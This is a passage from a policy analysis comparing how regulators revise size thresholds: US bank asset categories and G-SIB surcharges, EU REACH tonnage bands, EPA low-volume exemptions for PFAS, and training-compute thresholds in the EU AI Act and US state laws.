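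Only some of the 25 banks were fully released, because most had more than $100 billion in assets and the Federal Reserve used its discretion in 2019 to put those in Category IV or higher. The Federal Reserve estimated that its new categories would lower required capital at large banks by $11.5 billion, or 0.6%, and required liquid assets by $52 billion, or 2%. Lael Brainard, the only governor to vote against the change, objected that it went further than the 2018 act required and weakened safeguards that had not yet been tested in a downturn.

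Those percentages are small because they are industry averages, but the difference for a single bank could be large. The older rules would have required SVB to add about $14 billion in liquid assets by February 2023.

Congress raised the bank asset threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion in 2018 because it had changed its mind about which banks were dangerous. The US economy was about 37% larger in dollar terms in 2018 than in 2010, so a threshold that grew with it would have reached only about $69 billion. The change may have been reasonable, but regulators now make a different argument for indexing.

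### The attempt to tighten after 2023

The failures of spring 2023 prompted the regulators to reverse course, which they could do without Congress because they largely set capital requirements themselves. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed new capital rules for every bank with at least $100 billion in assets. Banks in the lower categories would have had to count losses on bonds they might sell and use most of the same risk calculations as the largest banks.

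According to EconoTimes, the proposal would require affected banks to hold an estimated 16% more of the highest-quality capital. Banks responded with an advertising campaign warning that mortgages and small-business loans would become more expensive. The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposal by four votes to two, with Michelle Bowman voting against it.

In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the vice chair for supervision, outlined a weaker version of the proposal. Required capital at the G-SIBs would rise by 9%, and banks between $100 billion and $250 billion would be exempt from almost everything except the rule on bond losses. The agencies never formally issued it. Barr left the supervision post in February 2025, after the change of president, and Bowman took it over.

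The next proposal, in March 2026, went the other way. Haas, Aguggia and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules to Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*, summarise the agencies' estimates:

| Plan | Banks | Change in required top-quality capital |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | $100 billion and above | +16% |
| September 2024 | G-SIBs | +9% |
| March 2026 | Categories I and II | −4.8% |
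| March 2026 | Categories III and IV | −5.2% |
| March 2026 | Community banks | −7.8% |

The groups are not identical, so the rows don't form one series, but the change of direction is clear. The Federal Reserve's board approved the 2026 proposals six to one, with Barr dissenting this time. Bowman called the departures from the international Basel agreement modest, while Barr counted more than 20 material ones, all downward.

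The 2026 proposals keep one lesson from SVB, the rule on bond losses for banks in Categories III and IV. The new risk calculations would be mandatory for Categories I and II and optional for Categories III and IV.

Part of the disagreement is about what went wrong at SVB in 2023. If the 2018 threshold left SVB under rules that were too light, the remedy is to lower it. Bowman blames slow supervision instead. 杨 reports in *美联储拟大改银行监管机制*, a Chinese article on a speech Bowman gave in October 2026, that an outside review Bowman commissioned found examiners had been slow to act on the risks they saw at SVB. Bowman plans to group supervision by the 12 regional Reserve Banks into five regions, each with one accountable head, and to rely less on committees.

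Supervisors knew about SVB's bond losses in 2022, which supports that diagnosis. But a bank's category also determines how many examiners it gets, so raising the thresholds while demanding quicker supervision will work only if banks below the new thresholds still get enough attention.

### The OCC's line of $700 billion

In 2018 Congress raised its own asset threshold for banks, but not the separate $50 billion threshold that the OCC had set in 2014 for its "heightened standards". These standards require a large national bank to have a written framework for managing risk, staff who check risks independently of those taking them, and a board that can challenge the managers. The OCC's threshold stayed at $50 billion for more than a decade.

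In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the asset threshold to $700 billion. PolicyRisk's *Bank Rules Loosen Up* (2025) reports that this would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight. (These 38 are banks the OCC supervises, not the 38 holding companies of the 2018 debate.) The OCC says the 30 banks no longer covered could design risk controls to fit their own business and spend the savings on computer systems and customer service.

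The OCC estimates that record-keeping takes each bank 3,776 hours a year, about the work of two full-time employees. Two salaries are trivial for a bank with $60 billion in assets that earns 1% on them, or $600 million a year. Most of the burden must therefore come from the staff and procedures that the standards require. The record-keeping figure excludes these, and they are the part of the burden that might prevent a failure.

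Under the proposal, the OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank that it judged highly complex or unusually risky, or to one whose parent controls a covered bank. Flagstar, with about $92 billion in assets, should fall under the standards today because of its size alone, but the proposal would require the OCC to designate it and justify the decision. Comments closed in March 2026, and the OCC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

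### Recalibrating the G-SIB score

The third of the March 2026 proposals concerns the extra capital that G-SIBs hold. Its largest change is to the coefficients, the multipliers in the method 2 score. The Federal Reserve fixed them in 2015 so that a bank could predict its score without knowing what its rivals had done, but acknowledged then that outside factors could push scores up.

Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined method 2 scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18%, while their method 1 scores, which compare them with banks around the world, fell by 3%. The Federal Reserve attributes the gap of about 20 percentage points to method 2's fixed coefficients and proposes to divide most of them by 1.2.

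The American G-SIBs expanded well beyond their earlier trend after 2020, but so did large banks elsewhere, and a measure of relative size can't detect growth that they all share. But the US economy also grew by about 36% in dollar terms over those five years. The scores rose by only half as much, so the correction looks moderate if harm depends on a bank's size relative to the economy. Measuring from 2015 instead would have cut the coefficients by 40%, according to Haas and colleagues.

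The proposal would also score short-term wholesale funding by its dollar amount, with a coefficient of about 0.23 points per $1 billion, instead of by its ratio to risk-weighted assets. Here are two invented banks that each rely on $300 billion of such funding:

| Bank | Risk-weighted assets | Funding points now | Funding points proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lender | $1,800 billion | 58 | 69 |
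| Trading firm | $600 billion | 175 | 69 |

This explains an unusual split among the banks. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, which have very large loan books, raised concerns about the change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley backed it. The Federal Reserve argues that a fire sale does as much damage whether or not the seller also has many risky loans. The coefficient would also reduce this group's share of the total score from about 30% to the 20% the Federal Reserve intended in 2015.

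A hypothetical bank has $600 billion of risk-weighted assets and a method 2 score of 250, of which 70 points come from $120 billion of short-term funding. Under the proposal, those 70 points would fall to about 28 and the other 180 to 150, for a total of about 178. On today's table, the bank's surcharge would fall from 1.5% to 1%, reducing its required capital by $3 billion, though the proposal's narrower steps would change the exact figure.

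The Federal Reserve expects the eight banks' combined surcharges to fall by about $23 billion, or 10%. Walker (2026) reported on 2 December, in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, that six US banks face higher surcharges at home than under the international Basel formula, and that the reforms could narrow the gap.

### Averages in place of year-end figures

Nine of the score's indicators now depend on a single day, 31 December. Under the proposal, banks would instead report daily or monthly averages, and the score would use the average over the calendar year.

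The Federal Reserve gives two reasons against measuring on a single date. The date may be unrepresentative, for example because it falls in a quiet season, and it encourages window dressing, in which banks temporarily shrink their positions to look smaller. The Federal Reserve cites evidence that American G-SIBs cut their derivatives at year-end by more than other banks do, which a quiet season would not explain.

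Averaging makes a brief cut nearly useless. A one-day cut of $1.5 trillion in derivatives now removes 2.3 points, but it would lower an average over about 250 business days by only $6 billion, or 0.009 points. Even a two-week cut would remove less than a tenth of a point.

Daily averages would apply to the items that are easiest to adjust: derivatives, securities held for trading or sale, and claims on and debts to other financial firms. The Federal Reserve accepts monthly values for items that are costlier to track. A bank could still adjust those at each month-end, but it would have to do so 12 times a year.

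Using averages also has unusually broad support. Barr's 2023 G-SIB proposal, which the Federal Reserve is now withdrawing, included them too, along with narrower steps between surcharges.

### Indexing

A fixed dollar threshold becomes stricter as prices rise. Bowman (2026) told a House committee in June that small, low-risk banks that merely grow with the economy end up under rules meant for much larger ones. Bowman's example was Regulation O, which limits a bank's loans to its own directors and managers. Bowman argues that its decades-old cut-offs now discourage local business owners from joining community bank boards.

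Large banks want the same treatment, and Bautzer (2026), in *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*, reported their hope that regulators would tie the triggers for tougher capital rules to economic growth. The choice of index makes a sizeable difference, as rough calculations from official data on growth and prices show:

| Line | Year set | 2025 value if tied to prices | 2025 value if tied to GDP |
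|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 2010 | $74 billion | $102 billion |
| $100 billion | 2018 | $128 billion | $149 billion |
| $250 billion | 2018 | $320 billion | $370 billion |

Indexing bank thresholds to GDP makes sense if the damage from a bank's failure depends on its size relative to the economy. Assets of $250 billion equalled about 1.2% of annual US GDP in 2018 and 0.8% in 2025. The case for indexing is weaker when depositors at many banks panic together, as they did in 2023, because that kind of panic depends more on what the banks have in common than on their size relative to GDP.

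The G-SIB proposal would adjust the method 2 coefficients every year by GDP growth, averaged over three years. If GDP and a bank with 200 points both grew by 5% a year, the bank's score would stay at 200. Under the present rule, the short-term funding part of the score, which is a ratio, would stay the same while the rest grew. If that part made up 60 of the 200 points, the score would reach about 288 after ten years, and the surcharge would rise from 1% to 1.5% even though the bank was no larger relative to the economy. If the proposed coefficients followed consumer prices instead of GDP, and prices rose by 2.5% a year, the score would rise to about 254 over the same ten years.

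Under this method, a recession would raise every score and require banks to hold more capital just when they can least afford it. The Federal Reserve would therefore leave the coefficients unchanged if the three-year average fell, and resume adjusting them only once the economy had passed its earlier peak.

The joint capital proposals would index certain dollar amounts to consumer prices every two years. The Federal Reserve is also developing a proposal to update fixed-dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years. In October, Berry reported that banks would need to be bigger before the tougher standards apply.

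Updating every five years is simple, but the threshold then moves in jumps. With growth of 5% a year, a $100 billion threshold would rise to about $128 billion at the first update. A bank at $98 billion in the fourth year would have good reason to delay growing for a few months, until the threshold rose. The notch would remain, but banks that grow only as fast as the economy would seldom reach it.

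Indexing the $100 billion threshold would have made little difference to Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which tripled in size in two years. If the threshold had been tied to GDP since 2018, it would have been about $134 billion in 2023, still far below SVB's $209 billion in assets.

The Federal Reserve can't index the $250 billion threshold because Congress wrote it into law. In September, Williams (2026) reported on Republican Senator Katie Britt's bill to index bank thresholds (*Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*).

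### What was final by December 2026

The changes that regulators had completed were mostly the smaller ones.

| Change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Community banks need a capital ratio of 8%, down from 9%, to use the simple test | Final; in force since 1 July |
| Stress-test results averaged over two years, with yearly public comment on models and scenarios | Final since 30 September |
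| Up to 188 more community banks may have 18 months between examinations | Adopted in September |
| OCC's heightened standards start at $700 billion | Proposed; apparently not final |
| New capital rules for all banks | Proposed; Bowman expects completion "shortly" |
| New G-SIB score, with averages and indexing | Proposed; Bowman expects completion "shortly" |
| Five-yearly indexing of the Federal Reserve's own thresholds | In preparation |
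| Indexing by statute | A Senate bill |

The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* (2026) reports that community banks now need a capital-to-assets ratio of 8%, down from 9%, to avoid having to weight their loans by risk. A bank with $5 billion in assets and $420 million of capital, a ratio of 8.4%, now qualifies for this exemption. A bank whose ratio falls below 8% has four quarters to recover instead of two. Regulators kept the $10 billion asset limit, so larger banks still do not qualify.

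*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports another vote of six to one. Averaging a bank's results over two years makes its capital requirement steadier. If the results imply a buffer of 3% one year and 5% the next, the bank needs 4%. A bad result also takes two years to have its full effect.

A housing act passed by Congress required the longer gap between examinations (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*).

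### REACH's duty to review

Before REACH, companies had to notify the authorities of new substances at volumes of 10 kilograms a year or more, but the roughly 100,000 substances already on sale in 1981 were exempt. This gave companies a reason to keep using old chemicals that nobody had tested. REACH put old and new substances under the same rule, which raised the threshold for new ones to one tonne a year.

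Legislators were unsure about the lowest bands, so they wrote reviews into Article 138 of REACH. The Commission had to consider whether to extend the chemical safety assessment, which starts at 10 tonnes, to smaller volumes. Its deadline was June 2014 for known carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants and June 2019 for other substances. It also had to review the data required between 1 and 10 tonnes as part of its five-yearly reports on REACH, and another clause covered polymers.

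Article 138 requires the Commission to carry out reviews but does not require it to propose changes afterwards. The Commission has to weigh the costs to companies against the benefits to health and the environment, and that comparison is hard to complete. A consultant can estimate the cost of an extra test by multiplying its price by the number of substances, but the benefit depends on how many unrecognised hazards the test would reveal, and nobody knows that until companies run it.

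The Commission paid for several such studies from 2012. Its reports of 2013 and 2018 led to no change in the lowest band. The review of known carcinogens and similar substances appeared in 2020, six years late, and included a count of 85 such substances that companies register only below 10 tonnes. Britain inherited the same duty when it left the EU's system, and its government likewise found it could estimate the costs but not the illnesses avoided.

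### A revision promised in 2020 and dropped in 2026

In October 2020 the Commission published a Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability, which promised to revise REACH. Under the plan, companies would have had to provide enough data to identify every carcinogen, whatever the volume. The Commission also planned to require registration of some polymers.

The Commission first planned to present the revision in 2022 and then put it off several times. Meanwhile, high energy prices hurt European chemical makers, and their complaints about regulation gained political influence. The Commission completed a draft in September 2025. On 26 September its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal panel that checks the evidence behind proposed laws, rejected the draft.

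Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told members of the European Parliament on 27 April 2026 that the Commission would not present the REACH revision at all. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), Roswall argued that this was a bad time to reopen the law because companies needed certainty. The article attributes the decision to pressure from member states, above all Germany, and from political parties.

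The Commission still plans to simplify REACH by changing its annexes. For this it needs the approval of a committee of officials from the member states but no new law. Parliament can't rewrite such a change, though it has a limited right to block one. The tests for each tonnage band are in the annexes, while the main thresholds and exemptions are in the articles, which only a new law can change:

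| Possible change | Where the present rule is | Can the Commission do it through the annexes? |
|---|---|---|
| Require a cell test for chromosome damage at 1 tonne | Annex VII | Yes |
| Require full Annex VII data for more substances | Annex III | Yes |
| Start the chemical safety assessment at 1 tonne | Article 14 | No |
| Start registration below 1 tonne | Article 6 | No |
| Make companies register polymers | Article 2 | No |

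The EU could therefore still require more data for the lowest tonnage band. The National Law Review points out that changes to annexes can have large effects, citing the new hazard classes that the Commission added to the EU's rules on classifying and labelling chemicals. But the Commission describes the revision as simplification, so it is at least as likely to remove tests as to add them.

### The American exception for PFAS

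The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has changed the threshold for its low-volume exemption once. It set the threshold at 1,000 kilograms a year in 1985 and raised it to 10,000 kilograms in 1995. When the EPA became concerned about PFAS, it kept the threshold and changed which substances could use the exemption.

The EPA has 30 days to review a low-volume application, and in that time it must be able to conclude that the chemical will not present an unreasonable risk. This was difficult for PFAS, even at small yearly volumes, because they persist for so long and the agency has so little data on most of them. In April 2021 the EPA announced that it expected to refuse most new low-volume applications for PFAS. It proposed a formal rule in May 2023 and finalized it in December 2024, and the rule took effect in January 2025.

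Under the rule, a new PFAS can't qualify for the low-volume exemption or for a similar one based on low releases and exposure. A company that wants to make 300 kilograms a year has to file the full notice and wait for a finding on the risk, as it would for 300 tonnes, and it can't avoid this by splitting production between subsidiaries. The rule defines PFAS by molecular structure, so a chemist can tell whether a substance is covered from its structural formula.

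The rule does not ban anything, and it left in place hundreds of exemptions the EPA had already granted to PFAS. It also works only for hazards a regulator can name in advance, so a dangerous new chemical from another family can still go through the 30-day review.

The European Commission could copy part of this through Annex III by requiring full Annex VII data for any PFAS in the lowest tonnage band. The change could not cover PFAS below one tonne.

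### Who moved each line

| Line | Who can change it | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion for stricter US bank standards | Congress | Raised to $250 billion | Eight years |
| Rules for US banks between $100 billion and $250 billion | Federal Reserve | Made lighter | 17 months after the 2018 act |
| Capital rules for banks above $100 billion | Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC | Tightening proposed, then abandoned | July 2023 to March 2026 |
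| $50 billion for OCC standards | OCC | Increase to $700 billion proposed | 11 years to a proposal |
| REACH's 1 and 10 tonnes | European Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | No change | 20 years and counting |
| Tests within each REACH band | Commission and a committee of member states | More or fewer tests possible | No date |
| US low-volume exemption | EPA | Raised from 1,000 to 10,000 kg | Ten years |
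| PFAS in the US exemption | EPA | Excluded at any volume | Under four years from the first announcement |

Every dollar or tonnage threshold in the table that has changed since its regulator set it has risen. Attempts to tighten the rules by size failed for banks after 2023 and for low-volume chemicals after 2020. The PFAS rule succeeded, and it affected only companies that wanted to make new chemicals in that notorious class. A lower general threshold would have covered thousands of firms with harmless products and given them all a reason to object.

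The instructions for reviewing the thresholds also differ. US law requires bank regulators to review their rules every ten years for outdated or unnecessary requirements, and the Federal Reserve links its G-SIB proposal to comments from that exercise. Article 138 of REACH calls for reviews of whether companies should do more. Each review is tilted toward one outcome, but only the American one has a well-organised group of firms that wants that outcome. Most of the workers and customers whom extra chemical tests would protect don't know which substances would be tested.

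How quickly a threshold could be revised depended mainly on whether the regulator could act without legislators. The Federal Reserve can rewrite its bank categories in a year or two, so it was able to relax them in 2019, and a later board could restore them. REACH's tonnage thresholds are much harder to change, so neither industry lobbying nor the Commission's plans have altered them.

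## How compute thresholds are being revised

Compute thresholds are much newer than REACH's tonnage thresholds or the American asset thresholds for banks, and no government has yet raised or lowered one that was in force. The United States abolished its first compute threshold after 15 months. The European Commission must keep its threshold up to date but has not yet adjusted it.

### The American line of 2023

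President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 contained the first American compute threshold. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations had to tell the federal government about the training run, its protections against theft of the model and its safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of proteins, the threshold was 10^23.

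The order gave no reason for either threshold. The higher one was about five times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, then the largest known run, so it would apply only to later models. The lower one was presumably set because biological models are small, and one might help someone design a toxin even if it could do little else. At least one model already exceeded the lower threshold. Chinese researchers had described xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train, a few months earlier.

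Biden's order told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Both numbers applied only until the department defined those conditions. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports and kept the general threshold at 10^26, but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI puts above 10^26, came out four weeks later. The order therefore never applied to a released model above the general threshold, though it may have obliged xAI to report Grok-3's training run.

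The number 10^26 survived in the California and New York laws.

### The Commission's duty to adjust 10^25

Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" so that it reflects the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a measure it adopts on its own under a power granted by an existing law. The European Parliament and the member states' Council can block the change but not rewrite it. According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the latest amendment to the Act, they have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three.

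The article names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the threshold, but these can justify opposite changes. There is reason to raise a fixed threshold when cheaper computing brings unremarkable models above it, and to lower it when better algorithms let strong models stay below it.

Political pressure has been to raise the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. Epoch AI's list from about that time suggests who would have benefited. Of the 33 models it put at 10^25 or more, only two came from an EU company, Mistral in France. They were listed at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25, so a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have excluded both.

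Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research, also supported a revision and a procedure for rebutting the presumption. In October 2025 the Commission's research centre published *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim et al., 2025). The study recommends reviewing the threshold regularly, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups, and proposes that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training.

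The Commission planned to brief member states' representatives on an update to the threshold at an AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. In February 2026 a leaked list of its priorities for the year included a delegated act on the threshold, "tentatively scheduled for 2026", according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). By April the Commission still had not committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

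The amendments to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, mostly postponed rules for high-risk AI systems. They did not change the articles on systemic-risk models, including the 10^25 figure, and they confirmed the Commission's power to change that figure. The AI Board met on 18 November. Uuk (2026), reporting on the meeting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, mentions a review of technological developments but no new threshold. As of early December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act to change it. If it adopted one in December, the change would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

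The leaked list also postponed work on the criteria for designating models below the threshold, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. The Commission may raise the threshold before it has explained how designation will work, even though a higher threshold would make it rely more on designation to reach dangerous models.

### How many models are above the lines

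Epoch AI counted at least 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It listed another 22 that might have passed that level, but it was not confident about them. Of the 25 models with a compute estimate, 12 were at 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more, and only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26.

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly because the largest training runs keep growing and more developers can afford runs of a given size. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP. Its median case assumes that compute for the largest run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. In the conservative case, investment levels off once companies finish the clusters already under construction. In the aggressive case, investors expect widespread automation and pay for a $1 trillion cluster by 2030.

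| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

In the median projection, the count of models roughly doubles every year. Epoch AI counts a model and its later post-trained versions once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one. Outsiders can't easily check how accurate the projection has been, because developers have not published compute figures for most of the strongest models of 2026.

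The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 catches more models. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit enforcing the rules currently has 36 staff. At that staffing level, there would be about three to nine models for each official. In July 2026 legislators also made the AI Office responsible for many AI systems that companies build on their own models. They promised it "adequate resources" without naming a sum.

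The ratio exaggerates the problem, since some of these models will have been withdrawn and others never sold in Europe. A regulator can also check a company's security and risk procedures once for several models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers, and 19 of the models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One round of testing is harder to apply to several models, because each new model may have abilities that the last one lacked.

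### Recommendations in California and New York

California will review the definitions in SB 53 every year, starting with recommendations due from the Department of Technology by 1 January 2027. The department must aim to keep the definition of "frontier model" limited to models at the frontier, and must take account of thresholds in federal law and international standards. It sends its recommendations to the legislature, which must pass a bill to change the definitions. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, and Epoch AI's median count would have doubled again by then.

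An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have created a faster procedure, with a state agency resetting the compute threshold every year by regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The annual resets would have kept the threshold current, but unelected officials would have decided which companies had duties.

Similarly, New York's new office can only recommend a new threshold, in its annual reports from 2028. In both states, the revenue test reduces the effect of an outdated threshold, because small developers avoid the heavier duties even if 200 models pass 10^26.

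### Four replacements for the present line

CERRE objects to the form of the EU threshold as well as its level, arguing that relying on one quantity departs from the AI Act's original technology-neutral approach. Critics and defenders of compute thresholds have proposed several replacements. The table applies an example of each to six models for which Epoch AI estimates both training compute and capability. The relative threshold is a tenth of Grok 4's estimated training compute, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The capability threshold, a score of 145 on Epoch AI's index, is invented for illustration.

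| Model | 10^25 (now) | 10^26 | Tenth of the largest run | Capability score of 145 | Developer spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| GPT-5 | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Spending not public |
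| Kimi K2.5 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Spending not public |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Spending not public |

**A higher fixed number** is the simplest change. Developers could still work out in advance whether a run would cross it. Moving the EU line to 10^26 would remove the needless burden on Llama 3.1, but it would also exempt GPT-5 and do nothing about the three Chinese models. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, then in about 18 months the new line would be as far behind it as the old one was when it was replaced. A line at 3 × 10^25 would fall that far behind in less than nine months.

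A relative threshold rises automatically as the largest training run grows. It usually covers any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Epoch AI projects about 11 such models in 2030 in its median case, 3 in its conservative case and 56 in its aggressive case. Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 a year through 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around these forecasts.

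If a threshold is set at 10% of the largest training run, one company's run can change the status of every other company's models. At the start of 2025, the largest run with an Epoch AI estimate was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26, so its release would have raised the threshold about ninefold in a day. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B would all have fallen below it, although none of them had become safer. A law could let a model keep the status it had at release, but a developer planning a run would still have to guess what its rivals were about to announce.

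The G-SIB score has a similar problem, which bank regulators reduce by publishing the world totals once a year. An AI regulator could set a new threshold every January, based on the largest training run reported the year before. That would require trustworthy reports from every leading developer. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify compute figures, since the strictest duties now depend on providers' own declarations.

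The Commerce Department used a different relative threshold in an export rule it issued in January 2025. The rule restricted transfers of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted those less powerful than the best open-weight model. The department dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

Capability tests sort the six models best, but the cutoff score of 145 was chosen with knowledge of the results. The tests work whether a model gained its capabilities through pre-training, reasoning training or distillation.

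Capability test scores come too late for duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft. Developers can forecast the scores, but two developers can make different forecasts in good faith. Results also depend on how much effort testers put in, and a developer that wants a low score has no reason to look for the prompts and tools that bring out a model's best work. Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench, so that test can no longer measure further improvement in hacking ability.

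Another study for the Commission's research centre, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes measuring how widely a model is used. A biased model does more damage when millions rely on it, and neither training compute nor test scores reflect how many people use a model. Reach doesn't capture the risk that a model will provide instructions for making a weapon, because a single user is enough to cause harm.

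**Rules on companies** would apply to AI developers as a whole instead of to individual models that cross a compute threshold. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their rules would cover developers that spend a large amount on AI research and development, possibly $1 billion a year. They argue that much of the danger comes from what a company does across all its models, such as how it guards its research and uses unreleased models internally. They also argue that triggers tied to individual models can become outdated as training methods change.

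This would close several of the gaps developers could use, because the cost of training a distillation teacher would count, as would the investors' money a start-up spends. Bank regulators already base duties on the size of the whole group.

A threshold based on company size can miss smaller companies that are dangerous, in AI as in banking, where Silicon Valley Bank was dangerous with $209 billion in assets. Like a compute threshold, a spending threshold would probably cover whoever first builds a model with a new dangerous ability but miss some of those who copy it. A regulator would also have to define AI research narrowly enough to exclude a retailer that spends heavily on recommendation software, which would give companies a reason to book costs in other categories.

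### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for keeping compute thresholds is that regulators need some way to choose which models must be tested. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written shortly after the veto of SB 1047, describes a two-stage system in which developers test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous abilities, and the government restricts only the models found to have them. The article argues that testing every new model would crush start-ups and waste effort on thousands of harmless systems. The other filters it considers, such as the number of users or demonstrated impact, predict ability less well.

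Epoch AI's figures give an idea of the saving. In May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23, and Epoch had identified 33 above 10^25. If a full set of tests cost $200,000 (an invented figure), testing the larger group would cost about $65 million and the smaller one $6.6 million. A regulator could also run standard benchmarks first to decide which models need the full tests. At $2,000 each, benchmarking all 324 would cost about $650,000, and if 60 scored high enough to need the full tests, the total would be about $12.7 million.

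The article suggests raising the compute threshold whenever tests show that a whole generation of models is safe. That was a reasonable plan in 2024, when, according to the article, existing models gave a would-be weapon maker little more help than a search engine did. Under that rule the threshold should not rise now, at least for cyberattacks, because Britain's AI Security Institute measured some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in models released in April 2026.

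If crossing the threshold leads only to a test, there is also less reason to set it high. A threshold of 4 × 10^24 would have caught all six models in the table. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude proxy should trigger only light duties. The EU could follow that principle with two thresholds, a low one that triggers testing and a higher one, or a test result, that triggers the full set of duties. The European Commission has left room for this by saying in its answers to common questions that it could add thresholds as well as adjust the existing one.

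A low compute filter also becomes outdated, and updating it adds to the regulator's work. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a model equal to DeepSeek V4 Pro could be trained with less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP about six months after V4 Pro came out. To keep catching such models, a regulator would have to lower the filter every year while the number of models above any fixed line was rising. At some point it would be testing almost every model, and the filter would no longer save it any work.
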